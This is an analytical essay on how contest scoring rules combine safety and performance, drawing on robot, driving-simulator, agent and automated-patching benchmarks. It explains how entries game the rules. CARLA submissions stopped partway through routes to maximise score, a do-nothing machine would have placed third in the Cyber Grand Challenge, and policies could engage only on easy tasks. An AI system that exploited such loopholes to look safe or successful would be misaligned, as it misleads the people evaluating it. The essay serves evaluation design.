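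scenario score = (product of the pass-or-fail conditions) × (weighted average of the other measures).

Without the progress condition, a parked car could score very well. Motional does not count a collision as the car's fault if the car was stationary. If a planner stopped the car in the road and another vehicle hit it from behind, as happened to several robotaxis in Wuhan, the planner would lose no safety points.

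Sometimes a car should stay where it is, for example in a traffic jam. Motional allows for this in the way it calculates progress:

progress ratio = max(car's progress, 0.1 m) ÷ max(expert's progress, 0.1 m), up to a maximum of 1.

If the expert drove 50 metres, a car that never moves has a ratio of 0.002 and scores zero. If the expert moved less than half a metre, the ratio is above 0.2 and the stationary car passes. That pass is reasonable in a single scenario, but the final score averages all scenarios, so an inactive planner scores higher if the organisers include more scenarios in which the expert barely moved.

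The floor is also low, and the score drops sharply just below it. The weighted average gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time gap from other traffic, 5 to progress, 4 to obeying the speed limit and 2 to comfort. A car that drives faultlessly but covers only 21% of the expert's distance scores (5 + 4 + 2 + 5 × 0.21) ÷ 16, or about 0.75. At 19%, it scores zero. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later version of the benchmark with more realistic traffic, adds a pass rate that counts a scenario only if every core measure is above 0.5, so the car that covers 21% would fail on progress.

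The simulated qualifying round of the BARN Challenge has a stricter floor, because the robot must finish. Xiao and colleagues give the score for each run as

score = success × OT ÷ clip(AT, 2·OT, 8·OT),

where success is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. AT is the time it took, and OT is the time it would take to drive the shortest path at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The clip function raises any AT below 2·OT to that value and lowers any AT above 8·OT to that one. For a 10-metre path, OT is five seconds. A robot that arrives within ten seconds scores 0.5, one that takes 20 seconds scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 seconds or longer scores 0.125. A robot that never leaves the start scores nothing.

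The BARN Challenge rules for 2025 again count a collision the same as a failure to reach the goal. A robot that would otherwise stop at a gap therefore loses nothing by trying to get through, even with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of crashing. This does little damage among simulated obstacles, but a delivery robot scored the same way would score no better by stopping for a pedestrian if stopping meant missing the delivery.

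This matters in *CeDR-Nav* (2026), which tests a navigation method of the same name against an earlier one, DRL-DCLP, on 300 BARN courses.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | BARN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeDR-Nav | 86.33% | 3.00% | 0.4313 |
| DRL-DCLP | 84.00% | 6.67% | 0.4200 |

CeDR-Nav has fewer than half as many collisions as DRL-DCLP, but its score is only 0.011 higher. Each score is almost exactly half the system's success rate, because nearly every successful run was fast enough to earn the maximum of 0.5. If DRL-DCLP had stopped safely every time it was about to collide, its score would still have been 0.42. Organisers who use a completion floor therefore need to report violations separately.

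BARN's time limits also show how a threshold can go out of date. The organisers chose the original limits of 4·OT and 8·OT by hand before the first contest in 2022. According to their report on the second contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023), entries had already reached 0.25, the maximum score under those limits. The organisers lowered the first limit to 2·OT for 2024, which doubled the maximum, and the best simulation entry that year scored 0.4762.

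### Robots that were safe because they touched nothing

ManiGuard, a benchmark of household tasks for robot arms, measures how much of a good safety record can come from inaction. Peng and colleagues built 200 simulated tasks in six families. In the Clutter family, the arm must pick an object out of crowded tableware without knocking anything over. In Cabinet, it must put an object into a drawer. The other four families involve taking objects from a stack, putting a lid on a container before moving it, closing a jar before lifting it, and cleaning a dirty container before pouring food into it.

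The researchers tested four neural networks that control the arm from camera images and written instructions: π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6. They tested the first three both as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. Fine-tuning used 40 examples per task, all successful and free of violations. GR00T N1.6 had no usable released version for this arm, so they tested only a fine-tuned one. Each network attempted every task three times, for 600 runs in total, and then repeated them all under four changes to the scene or instruction.

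A monitor checked each run for violations but never stopped it, so the researchers could record safety and success independently. This gives four possible outcomes:

- **Safe success:** the arm completes the task without a violation.
- **Unsafe success:** it completes the task but commits a violation on the way.
- **Safe failure:** it commits no violation but does not complete the task.
- **Unsafe failure:** it commits a violation and does not complete the task.

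Safe failures include both runs in which the arm tried carefully and runs in which it never tried. To separate them, Peng and colleagues call a run "engaged" from the moment any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. They do not count earlier violations against the network, since these reflect how the scene was set up.

The following table shows the results on the unaltered tasks. The last column covers engaged runs only.

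| Network | No violation | Task completed | Safe success | Engaged | Violations when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, as released | 83.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 56.3% | 29.6% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 76.2% | 32.0% | 27.0% | 95.8% | 24.8% |
| π0.5, as released | 77.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 82.5% | 31.8% | 29.8% | 83.7% | 20.9% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 83.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
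| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 88.7% | 42.1% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 72.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% | 87.0% | 32.2% |

The released networks look safe, with no violation in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of tasks. In between half and four-fifths of their safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Ranking on safety alone would put the released π0 first and the released SmolVLA second, although together they completed only four tasks in 1,200 runs, and only one of those without a violation. The fine-tuned π0.5, which completed 179 of its 600 tasks safely, would come third.

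Ranking by task completion alone would also be misleading. The fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same number of tasks, but π0 had violations in 23.8% of runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. Across the fine-tuned networks, 6% to 21% of successful runs included a violation. Peng and colleagues therefore use the safe-success rate as a main measure, which in effect sets a performance floor for each episode by requiring the task to be completed.

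This measure also transferred better to real hardware. The researchers ran three of the fine-tuned networks on a physical arm in 12 conditions that roughly matched simulated ones, with 30 runs of each. Safe-success rates in simulation and reality were closely correlated (r = 0.88), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). A safety score from a simulated contest may therefore poorly predict which entry would have the fewest violations on real hardware.

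### Separating caution from inaction

Since a violation counts only after the arm has engaged, the overall violation rate is a product:

violation rate = engagement rate × violation rate once engaged.

The overall violation rate is the engagement rate times the violation rate once engaged. For π0.5 as released, this is 0.413 × 0.540 = 0.223. After fine-tuning, it is 0.837 × 0.209 = 0.175. The network engaged about twice as often, but its violation rate once engaged fell by more than half, so the overall rate went down.

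Fine-tuning SmolVLA, by contrast, made it less likely to commit a violation when it acted, but it acted so much more often that its overall violation rate more than doubled. As released, it engaged in 198 of 600 runs and had violations in 101 of them, for an overall rate of 0.330 × 0.510 = 0.168. After fine-tuning, it engaged in a larger share of runs (0.887) and had violations in a smaller share of those (0.421), for an overall rate of 0.887 × 0.421 = 0.373. A contest scored on S alone would count this improvement as a severe decline.

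The same product can reveal a false improvement. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered the fine-tuned SmolVLA's violation rate from 37.3% to 31.3%. But its violation rate when it engaged stayed at 42%, so the drop came entirely from engaging less often. Its safe successes fell from 45 to 3.

If entries were scored only on the runs in which they engage, an entry could raise its score by engaging only when the task is easy. Always-fallback could not gain from this rule if "engaged" meant acting on the controller's proposals, and Block-all would have no runs to score.

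In ManiGuard's results, no network had a violation in the Clutter family, which makes up 55 of the 200 tasks. Suppose someone changed the fine-tuned SmolVLA so that it acted only on Clutter tasks and stayed still on all the others. Its share of engaged runs without a violation would rise from 57.9%, the lowest of the fine-tuned networks, to 100%. It would lose only one of its 45 safe successes, because the other 44 were in Clutter. Its safe-success rate would fall only from 7.5% to 7.3%, too little to expose the change, but the drop in its engagement rate from 88.7% to 24% would expose it.

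Organisers who score only engaged runs should therefore also set a floor on engagement, preferably for each family of tasks. An average floor is not enough, because a model can pass it while failing every task in some families. Of the fine-tuned π0.5's 179 safe successes, 132 were in Clutter and none were in the Cabinet or container-cleaning families. It would still pass an average floor of 20% on safe success on its Clutter results alone.

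A policy can also meet a floor by doing the minimum that counts as an attempt. In ManiGuard, one touch is enough, so an arm that touched the jar and then froze would count as both engaged and safe. Freezing at that point could avoid many violations. In the stacking tasks, half of the fine-tuned π0.5's violations came at least 25% of the way through the time remaining after first contact. A floor based on progress, such as nuPlan's, is harder to meet with so little action, and one based on completion is harder still.

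### The same action in a safe world and an unsafe one

A floor on attempts is also difficult to apply because sometimes the right thing to do is not to act. An AI agent should refuse to make a payment that nobody has approved. If the organisers count every refusal as a failed attempt, they penalise good judgement, but if they excuse every refusal, Block-all meets the floor.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) deals with this by testing each action in two simulated worlds that are identical except for one fact, such as whether an approval exists. A language model agent chooses one of three actions, which it cannot try first, and a program carries out that choice in both worlds.

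| Action | Benign world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the missing requirement first, then act | Success | Success without a violation |
| Act at once | Success | Violation |
| Do nothing | No success | No violation, no success |

The violation rate in the risky world measures safety, and the success rate in the benign world measures performance. An inactive agent scores zero on both. Since acting is always permissible in the benign world, organisers can set a minimum success rate there without penalising a justified refusal.

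Zhu used these pairs to study how messages between AI agents affect safety. In teams of four, three agents prepared a recommendation for the fourth, which then chose an action. Zhu delivered the message, replaced it with a neutral one of the same format, or hid it. Each condition had 960 cases, from 48 pairs of worlds, four models and five repetitions.

| Condition | Violations in the risky world | Success in the benign world |
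|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral message | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Message hidden | 1.0% | 55.9% |

A gatekeeper that blocked all messages would look excellent on safety alone. With a 50% floor on benign success, hiding the message would still win. The neutral message would win with a 60% floor, and the original message would win with a 70% floor, despite its 21.4% violation rate.

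Part of the fall in violations came with a rise in inaction. In a follow-up with 959 cases, the agent did nothing in 39 after receiving the original message and in 293 after receiving a neutral one. Violations fell from 22.7% to 6.3%, but the share of cases it completed safely in the risky world also fell, from 73.2% to 63.2%.

A single agent that did all the work in four passes avoided the trade-off, with a violation rate of 0.7% and a benign success rate of 93.2%. It would have beaten all three team conditions at any floor up to 93%. Zhu cautions that the comparison does not isolate the effect of using one agent, because the agent also had different information from the teams.

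Blocking messages could also increase violations. In 12 further pairs of worlds, the agent needed a message to learn how to meet the missing requirement. Hiding the message raised the violation rate from zero to 10% and cut safe completions from 88.7% to 14.6%. Zhu built these tasks to depend on the message, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often. All the tasks are synthetic, and no human reviewers checked how realistic they are.

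Zhu also tried two instructions to make the agent more careful. Telling it to treat recommendations as evidence rather than authority reduced violations by 9.4 percentage points and benign success by 17.7. Telling it to check the requirements before acting reduced both violations and benign success by 8.9 points. If both versions cleared the floor, the first would win because it reduced violations by 0.5 points more, even though it reduced benign success by about twice as much.

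## Adding or multiplying safety and performance into one score

A combined score changes a little with each delivery and each collision, so it avoids the sudden jump that a performance floor creates. But any formula that combines S and P also sets how many deliveries make up for one collision, whether or not the organisers have considered that number.

### Ranking by safety first

The strictest way to combine the two scores is to rank entries on S and use P only to break ties. In the delivery contest, this puts Always-fallback first and Careful third, because no number of deliveries can make up for a collision.

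The organisers could treat S scores within 0.01 of each other as ties. Careful (0.99) would then tie with Always-fallback (1.00) on safety and beat it on P. But this can make the ranking circular. Suppose another team enters a gatekeeper called Brisk, with an S of 0.98 and a P of 0.90. Brisk ties with Careful on safety and beats it on performance, but loses to Always-fallback, whose S is 0.02 higher. Each of the three gatekeepers loses to one of the others, so there is no winner.

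Fixed bands would prevent this. For example, the organisers could treat every S of 0.98 or more as equal. Within the top band, this amounts to limiting violations and ranking on performance, and it brings back the cliff.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1, and performance the rest:

score = w·S + (1 − w)·P.

In a test of 1,000 episodes, one more episode with a collision lowers the score by w/1,000, and one more delivery raises it by (1 − w)/1,000. One collision therefore cancels out w/(1 − w) deliveries, and the winner depends on this ratio.

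| Weight on safety | Deliveries that one collision cancels out | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.242 | Fewer than 0.32 | Allow-all |
| 0.242 to 0.750 | 0.32 to 3 | Permissive |
| 0.750 to 0.980 | 3 to 50 | Careful |
| Above 0.980 | More than 50 | Always-fallback |

The boundaries come from comparing pairs of entries. Careful makes 500 more deliveries than Always-fallback and has ten more collisions, so the two score the same when a collision cancels out 50 deliveries, a weight of 50/51, or 0.980. Careful makes 800 more deliveries than Block-all, so Block-all scores higher than Careful only when a collision cancels out more than 80 deliveries, a weight above 0.988. Block-all never wins, because Always-fallback has the same S and a higher P.

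A safety weight of 0.9 makes hitting a person or a vehicle equivalent to nine undelivered parcels, though it may look like a strong commitment to safety. Few organisers would defend that equivalence in public. If they equated a collision with 1,000 undelivered parcels instead, the weight would be 0.999 and Always-fallback would win.

That result may be right. If a collision outweighs more than 50 deliveries, a town as dangerous as the simulated one would be better off with the fallback controller. But organisers usually make a test more dangerous than ordinary use, so that violations are frequent enough to count. Suppose dangerous situations are 100 times as common in the test as on real streets, and collisions rise in proportion. Each collision in the test then represents a hundredth of a collision in service. If a real collision cancels out 1,000 parcels, a collision in the test should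 cancel out ten parcels, which gives a weight of 0.909, and Careful wins. To justify a weight, organisers must therefore estimate how much more dangerous their test is than the real world.

Weighted sums have an advantage over floors. An entry that switches at random between two controllers scores the average of the two, so it can't beat the better one. At a weight of 0.9, Careful scores 0.971 and Always-fallback 0.930. Mixed, the random combination that won under a floor of 0.50, scores 0.946.

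### Multiplying the two scores

Multiplying S by P gives an entry a combined score of zero if either S or P is zero. The table compares this product with three weighted sums. Its last column shows a variant that raises S to the tenth power before multiplying.

| Entry | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.99 | S × P | S¹⁰ × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-all | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-fallback | 0.650 | 0.930 | 0.993 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
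| Careful | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.792 | 0.724 |
| Permissive | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.551 |
| Allow-all | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.700 | 0.028 |

Multiplying S and P ranks Block-all last without requiring a choice of weight. It also ranks Permissive first, although it has five times as many collisions as Careful. The product depends on relative changes, and going from Careful to Permissive lowers S by 4% but raises P by 15%, so the product goes up. Allow-all, with 300 collisions, scores more than twice as much as Always-fallback, which has none.

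The same arithmetic gives developers little incentive to improve safety further once S is high. If the makers of Careful cut its collisions from ten to one, the product would rise from 0.792 to 0.799, the same increase as if Careful delivered seven more parcels.

Raising S to a power k makes safety count for more, and Block-all still scores zero. The organisers again have to choose a number, but Careful wins for any k between about 3.4 and 97.

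If the controller is already fairly safe, the product also favours an entry that changes nothing. Allow-all has a P of 1, so its product is the unguarded controller's own safety score. If that controller had no violation in more than 80% of episodes, Allow-all would beat Careful, even if Careful prevented every collision. Above 92%, it would beat Permissive too. Raising S to a power k helps only if k is matched to how often the unguarded controller has violations. If it has them in 1% of episodes, k must be at least 23 for a perfectly safe Careful to beat Allow-all.

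### How the Cyber Grand Challenge scored programs

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scored its Cyber Grand Challenge with a product. The machines in that contest repaired programs and did not guard a controller. But a repaired program has the same two duties as a gatekeeper, since it has to stop attacks and let legitimate use continue. The score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation.

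Availability measured how well the program still worked after the repair, and security measured whether it withstood attacks. Evaluation was a bonus for finding a working attack on the original program or, in the final, on opponents' versions. Price and colleagues explain that they multiplied the three to signal that all were equally important and that excelling at one would not be enough.

To measure availability, the organisers had each program's author write a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, each with an input and a check on the response. Availability was the lower of two scores, one for functionality and one for resource use. The functionality score depended on the share of tests that the repaired program passed. The resource score depended on the largest of three numbers: the increase in memory use, the increase in processor time, and a quarter of the increase in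 file size. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines the increase in processor time as the repaired program's total over all the tests, divided by the original's total, minus one. A repair that used 8% more memory and 3% more processor time and made the file 60% larger would count as a 15% increase, because a quarter of 60% is more than either of the other two increases.

The organisers then converted each number into a score using a curve that fell more than proportionally. In the qualifying round, overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and overhead of 100% or more reduced availability to zero. In the final, the penalty-free limit was 5%, which Price and colleagues considered closer to what industry would accept.

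A program that shuts down as soon as it starts, the counterpart of Block-all, is immune to attack but fails the functionality tests. Its availability is therefore zero, and because the score multiplies security by availability, its score is zero however high its security.

The curves had side effects, however. Many of the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. The organisers had padded each program with an embedded PDF and a calculation that processed it, so that small additions would matter less. Before the final, teams could discover that the programs did not need this padding. Removing it freed enough memory and time to add general-purpose defences with little penalty, although the organisers had designed the penalties to encourage precise repairs. One team also wrote attacks that, after scoring, put an opponent's computer into an endless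 loop, which could slow the opponent's other programs and lower their availability.

### An entrant that changed nothing

In the qualifying round, a team that handed back the original programs scored zero. The machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. The organisers tested each returned program with reference attacks, which the program's author had written. Security was zero unless the program withstood at least one of them. Otherwise it was

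1 + ½ × (reference score + opponents' score),

where the second score was 1 if the program withstood every attack that other teams had submitted, and 0 if it did not. A machine that repaired a program perfectly without finding an attack scored 2, and one that also found an attack could score 4.

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, seven machines competed over 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. The machines now attacked one another. The organisers dropped the reference attacks because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs, so an attack written for the original would rarely work after the first round. Security was now 2 if no opponent broke into the program during the round, and 1 otherwise. The organisers multiplied the result by 100 and added up the scores for all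 programs and rounds.

A machine that did nothing now earned 200 points for each program nobody broke into and 100 for each program somebody did. fuzyll (2016) used the organisers' published data to calculate what such a machine would have scored in total.

| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Do-nothing machine (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish | 254,452 |
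| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

Doing nothing would have come third, which was worth $750,000. It scored 45% of the maximum possible 568,800 points, and the winner scored 47%.

Mayhem, the winner, built its whole lead over the do-nothing machine in the first 30 rounds, after which it was 11,701 points ahead. In the remaining 66 rounds, it scored 159 points fewer than a machine that did nothing from the start.

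### Why doing nothing paid

Three features of the final combined to produce this result.

Without reference attacks, a program with a security hole lost points only if an opponent found the hole, so the security score measured the opponents' skill at attacking as much as a machine's own skill at defending. If the organisers had successfully attacked every unrepaired program in every round and counted each attack as a break-in, the do-nothing machine would have earned 100 points each time, or 142,200 in total. The last-placed machine actually scored 236,248, but it and the others would also have lost points wherever they had left a hole open.

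Price and colleagues report that the machines proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. Fuzyll's totals give 1,422 cases, counting each program once for every round it was in play. The do-nothing machine would have lost 100 points to break-ins in 259 of them, or 18%. In the other 82%, an untouched program earned full marks for security, which is the weakness of multiplying safety by performance when danger is rare.

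Repairing a program also meant losing points. When a machine replaced a program, its availability for that program was zero for one round, while opponents inspected the new version. If opponents could break into a program in every round, it scored 100 points a round without a repair. After a perfect repair, it scored nothing for one round and 200 in each round after that, so it drew level after two rounds and gained from then on. If the repair reduced availability to 0.5 or less, the machine never recovered the lost points. If nobody was going to attack the program, the repair lost 200 points and gained nothing.

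A machine that replaced all 82 programs once would have wasted 200 points on each of the 62 that nobody broke into, or 12,400 points in total. That is more than the difference between the scores of Mayhem and the do-nothing machine. Price and colleagues conclude that the best policy was to wait for a successful attack before repairing a program. Some teams came close to this policy, but one replaced all except three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them. In the third round, Mechaphish scored 850 points when doing nothing would have earned 2,600, probably because it was replacing many programs at once.

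Fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation relies on the organisers' scoring of each round, which fuzyll could not fully audit. And 258,500 may be too high, because some attacks that failed against every machine's repaired version of a program might have worked on the original. The do-nothing machine was 4,048 points ahead of Mechaphish, so 41 break-ins beyond the 259 would have moved it down to fourth. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low, because fuzyll assumed that an attack that worked on one machine's version of a program would also work on the original. The opponents' scores would also have changed, because a machine with no repairs is an easy target and each successful attack on it would have raised the attacker's evaluation score. Third place is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the do-nothing machine's total would have been close to those of the real machines.

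Fuzyll thought the design was still sound and the result mainly showed how hard the task was. Leaving out the reference attacks favoured machines that could both repair a hole and demonstrate an understanding of it, as the organisers wanted. The task's difficulty explains the active machines' low scores, but an inactive machine would have scored so high because of the scoring rule. Price and colleagues acknowledge that using reference attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend their programs.

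### Patches that break the program

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ended in August 2025. In the final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 software projects (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The systems could use large language models to find security holes and write patches to fix them.

The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide gives a patch up to six points, falling to three by the deadline. A patch earns no points unless it closes at least one known hole and passes every functionality test.

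Each challenge's total is multiplied by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. The factor is almost 1 when 90% of submissions are accurate, 0.94 at 50% and 0.87 at 40%. Patches affect it as follows.

| Patch | Points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a hole and passes all tests | 3 to 6 | Raises it |
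| Closes a hole but fails a functionality test | 0 | None |
| Closes no known hole | 0 | Lowers it |
| Does not build into a working program | 0 | Lowers it |
| No patch submitted | 0 | None |

The scoring thus treats a patch that breaks the program more leniently than one that fixes nothing. The guide's reason is that programmers normally submit a change, see which automatic tests it fails and try again. The organisers also did not want to punish systems for failures they could not have foreseen, since the systems might not have been able to run the tests.

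Inaction earned nothing in AIxCC, because a system scored only by finding, fixing or correctly assessing something. Two close competitors, Trail of Bits and Theori, stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta built most of its winning margin afterwards. Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, by contrast, Mayhem kept collecting points after it stopped working. Theori would have come second in AIxCC if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

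AIxCC also counted a patch as closing a security hole only if it withstood every known attack on that hole, including the organisers' own and those of all the teams. A gatekeeper contest could similarly plant known dangers in its episodes and give points for each one that the gatekeeper stops while the robot still makes its delivery.

However, a functionality score is only as reliable as its tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the contest's 63 planted holes, with an example attack for each, and had two reviewers check the resulting patches by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, 20 out of 53 from one tool and 26 out of 57 from the other were wrong. Some closed only part of the hole, and some changed how the program behaved in ways the tests did not cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.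 A gatekeeper's performance score could miss damage in the same way, for instance if it counted deliveries without checking whether the parcels had arrived intact.

The organisers relied on written rules and human review to catch what the tests might miss. Under the heading "No Superman Defenses", the guide rejects unrealistic patches that hide a problem. In its example, a program crashes because it releases the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory as it ran. The guide also forbids teams to exploit the scoring formula, though the organisers admit they cannot rule out loopholes in it.

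### CARLA and the best moment to stop

A product can still reward inaction partway through an episode, as it did on a public leaderboard for driverless-car software. CARLA is a driving simulator, and entrants to its leaderboard submit software that drives a simulated car along set routes through traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the score for a route as the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor:

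- hitting a pedestrian: 0.50
- hitting another vehicle: 0.60
- hitting a fixed object: 0.65
- running a red light: 0.70
- running a stop sign: 0.80

A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian and runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 24.5. A car that never moves completes 0% and scores zero. But a car can drive part of the way and then stop. The simulator ends the route after 180 seconds without any action from the car, and the car keeps its score.

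Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the fraction driven. Suppose infractions happen at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies the penalty by a factor I, on average. After L·x kilometres, the expected score is approximately

D(x) = 100 · x · I^(L·x).

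The first x makes the score grow in proportion to distance, while the power of I shrinks it exponentially. To find the maximum, take the logarithm of D and set its derivative to zero:

1/x + L · ln I = 0, so x = −1 ÷ (L · ln I).

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L as 10.295 and I as 0.43 for their own software. Since ln 0.43 is −0.844, x is 1 ÷ (10.295 × 0.844), or 0.115. The car should stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.18 kilometres.

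The best distance is x times L, or −1 ÷ ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. A car with this rate of infractions should drive 1.18 kilometres whether its destination is two kilometres away or 200. The penalty at that distance is always 1/e, or about 0.37.

Stopping early raises the score whenever the best x is below 1, which happens when I is below e^(−1/L). For these routes, the threshold is 0.907. A car whose only infraction is running one red light every 3.7 kilometres is right at the threshold, and a car that drives worse than this scores higher by stopping early.

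Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this on 20 long routes. Because L and I were only estimates, they made two versions of the software stop the car after 1.5 kilometres. One version had not been trained on the test town.

| Software | Stops early | Route completed | Average penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
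| Test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping raised the first version's score more than fivefold, although the car drove no better and covered about a sixth of the distance. The formula predicts a score of 4.2 for stopping at the best moment, which is close to the measured 5.10. The measured score for driving on, 0.96, is much higher than the formula predicts, probably because a few lucky routes with low penalties raised the average.

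All the good submissions had a route completion of 18.1% or less on the official test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that they all used early stopping, whether or not their makers intended it, though a car can also fail to finish because it gets stuck. The leading entry scored 6.9 out of 100. PDM-Lite, a hand-written driver with access to the simulator's internal information, scored 40.20 on the validation routes without stopping early.

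A gatekeeper contest with long episodes and multiplied penalties would have the same problem. A gatekeeper could let the robot work for the first hour of the day and then block everything.

### The formula that replaced it

CARLA changed the scoring in March 2025. According to its announcement, participants had discovered that they could score highest by ending the simulation partway, which went against the spirit of the leaderboard because they were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software.

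The score is still the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty, but CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives a new formula for the penalty:

penalty = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions).

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a fixed object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The new penalty is a reciprocal, so each further infraction takes away less than the one before. CARLA's announcement calls the penalty linear, but only the sum in the denominator is linear.

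Suppose again that infractions happen at a steady rate, so that the sum grows by c for each kilometre. The expected score is then approximately

D(x) = 100·x ÷ (1 + c·L·x),

and its derivative is 100 ÷ (1 + c·L·x)². This is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. It also keeps getting smaller, so each kilometre adds less than the last.

The next table applies both formulas to a car with an I of 0.43 on a route of 10.295 kilometres. All the infractions are assumed to be collisions with other vehicles, which gives about 1.65 collisions per kilometre and a c of 1.16.

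| Fraction of route driven | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.24 | 3.13 |
| 11.5% | 4.23 | 4.85 |
| 25% | 2.85 | 6.29 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 7.19 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.75 |

Under the new formula, the car scores higher if it finishes the route, but the second half adds only about half a point and involves eight or nine more collisions. If those collisions deserve a larger penalty, the formula has removed the reward for stopping by penalizing further crashes too little.

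A steady rate is also an assumption, and when it does not hold, a car may still gain by stopping. Suppose a good driver has completed 80% of a route without an infraction and expects to hit a pedestrian at a difficult junction ahead. It scores 80 if it stops and 50 if it goes on and hits the pedestrian. A poor driver that can count its own collisions has a similar choice. If the car in the table happened to drive the first fifth of a route without a collision, it would score 20 by stopping there and about 10 by driving on at its usual rate. Such a start would occur on only about 3% of routes, but developers could write software to take advantage of it.

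Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, which multiplies the percentage completed by the penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty. If the rate of infractions is steady, the score is then 100·x·I, which rises linearly to the end of the route. Continuing would also raise the lucky car's expected score. It would have 20 points after a clean first fifth, but if it finished the route at its usual infraction rate, its expected score would be about 51, because the clean start would still lower its average rate over the whole route.

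### Testing a rule before the contest

Price and colleagues advise organisers to test a scoring rule on imaginary teams, such as teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, balance the two, or act at random. Each team may reveal a different way to score well without doing what the organisers want.

The organisers had done this themselves. It was one reason they required programs in the qualifying round to withstand at least one reference attack. It also led them to add a round of downtime after each replacement in the final, to stop machines from constantly replacing their programs. That penalty then helped the do-nothing machine. Organisers should therefore repeat all the tests whenever they change a rule, including those the old version passed.

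The results also depend on what the other entrants do. In Price and colleagues' two-team example of the final, if neither team attacked, a team that did nothing scored 2 for a program, the same as a team that repaired it perfectly. The example left out the round of downtime, and counting it would have put the do-nothing team ahead.

A short calculation shows that the two strategies would have earned similar scores. Each program was in play for about 17 rounds on average. Leaving aside the bonus for attacks, a machine that replaced every program once, with perfect repairs, would have averaged about 188 points per program per round. With break-ins in 18% of cases, a machine that did nothing averaged 182. If the repairs had reduced availability by just 5%, the defender's average would have dropped to 179. If opponents had broken in less than about 11.5% of the time, doing nothing would have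 beaten even perfect repairs. The organisers could not have known the rate of break-ins in advance, but they could have tried the calculation with several rates.

For the delivery contest, the organisers can write the test entries themselves in very little time:

- Block-all, Always-fallback and Allow-all
- a gatekeeper that blocks a random share of actions
- a random mixture of a real gatekeeper and the fallback controller
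- a gatekeeper that lets the robot work for part of the episode and then blocks everything

They should run these test entries alongside a simple but genuine gatekeeper, using the contest's scoring program. If any test entry beats the genuine one, the rule needs changing. They should also repeat the runs with safer and more dangerous controllers. With the unguarded controller in the example, the product ranks Allow-all below Careful, so the rule appears sound, but Allow-all wins when the controller is safe in 95% of episodes.

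These entries would not reveal that the product ranks Permissive above Careful, since neither is inactive. To check that ranking, the organisers can run one gatekeeper at two levels of suspicion, show people who might use the service how many collisions and deliveries each version produced, and ask which version they would choose. If most choose the version that the rule ranks lower, the organisers have given collisions the wrong weight.

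## Comparing entries by their Pareto frontier

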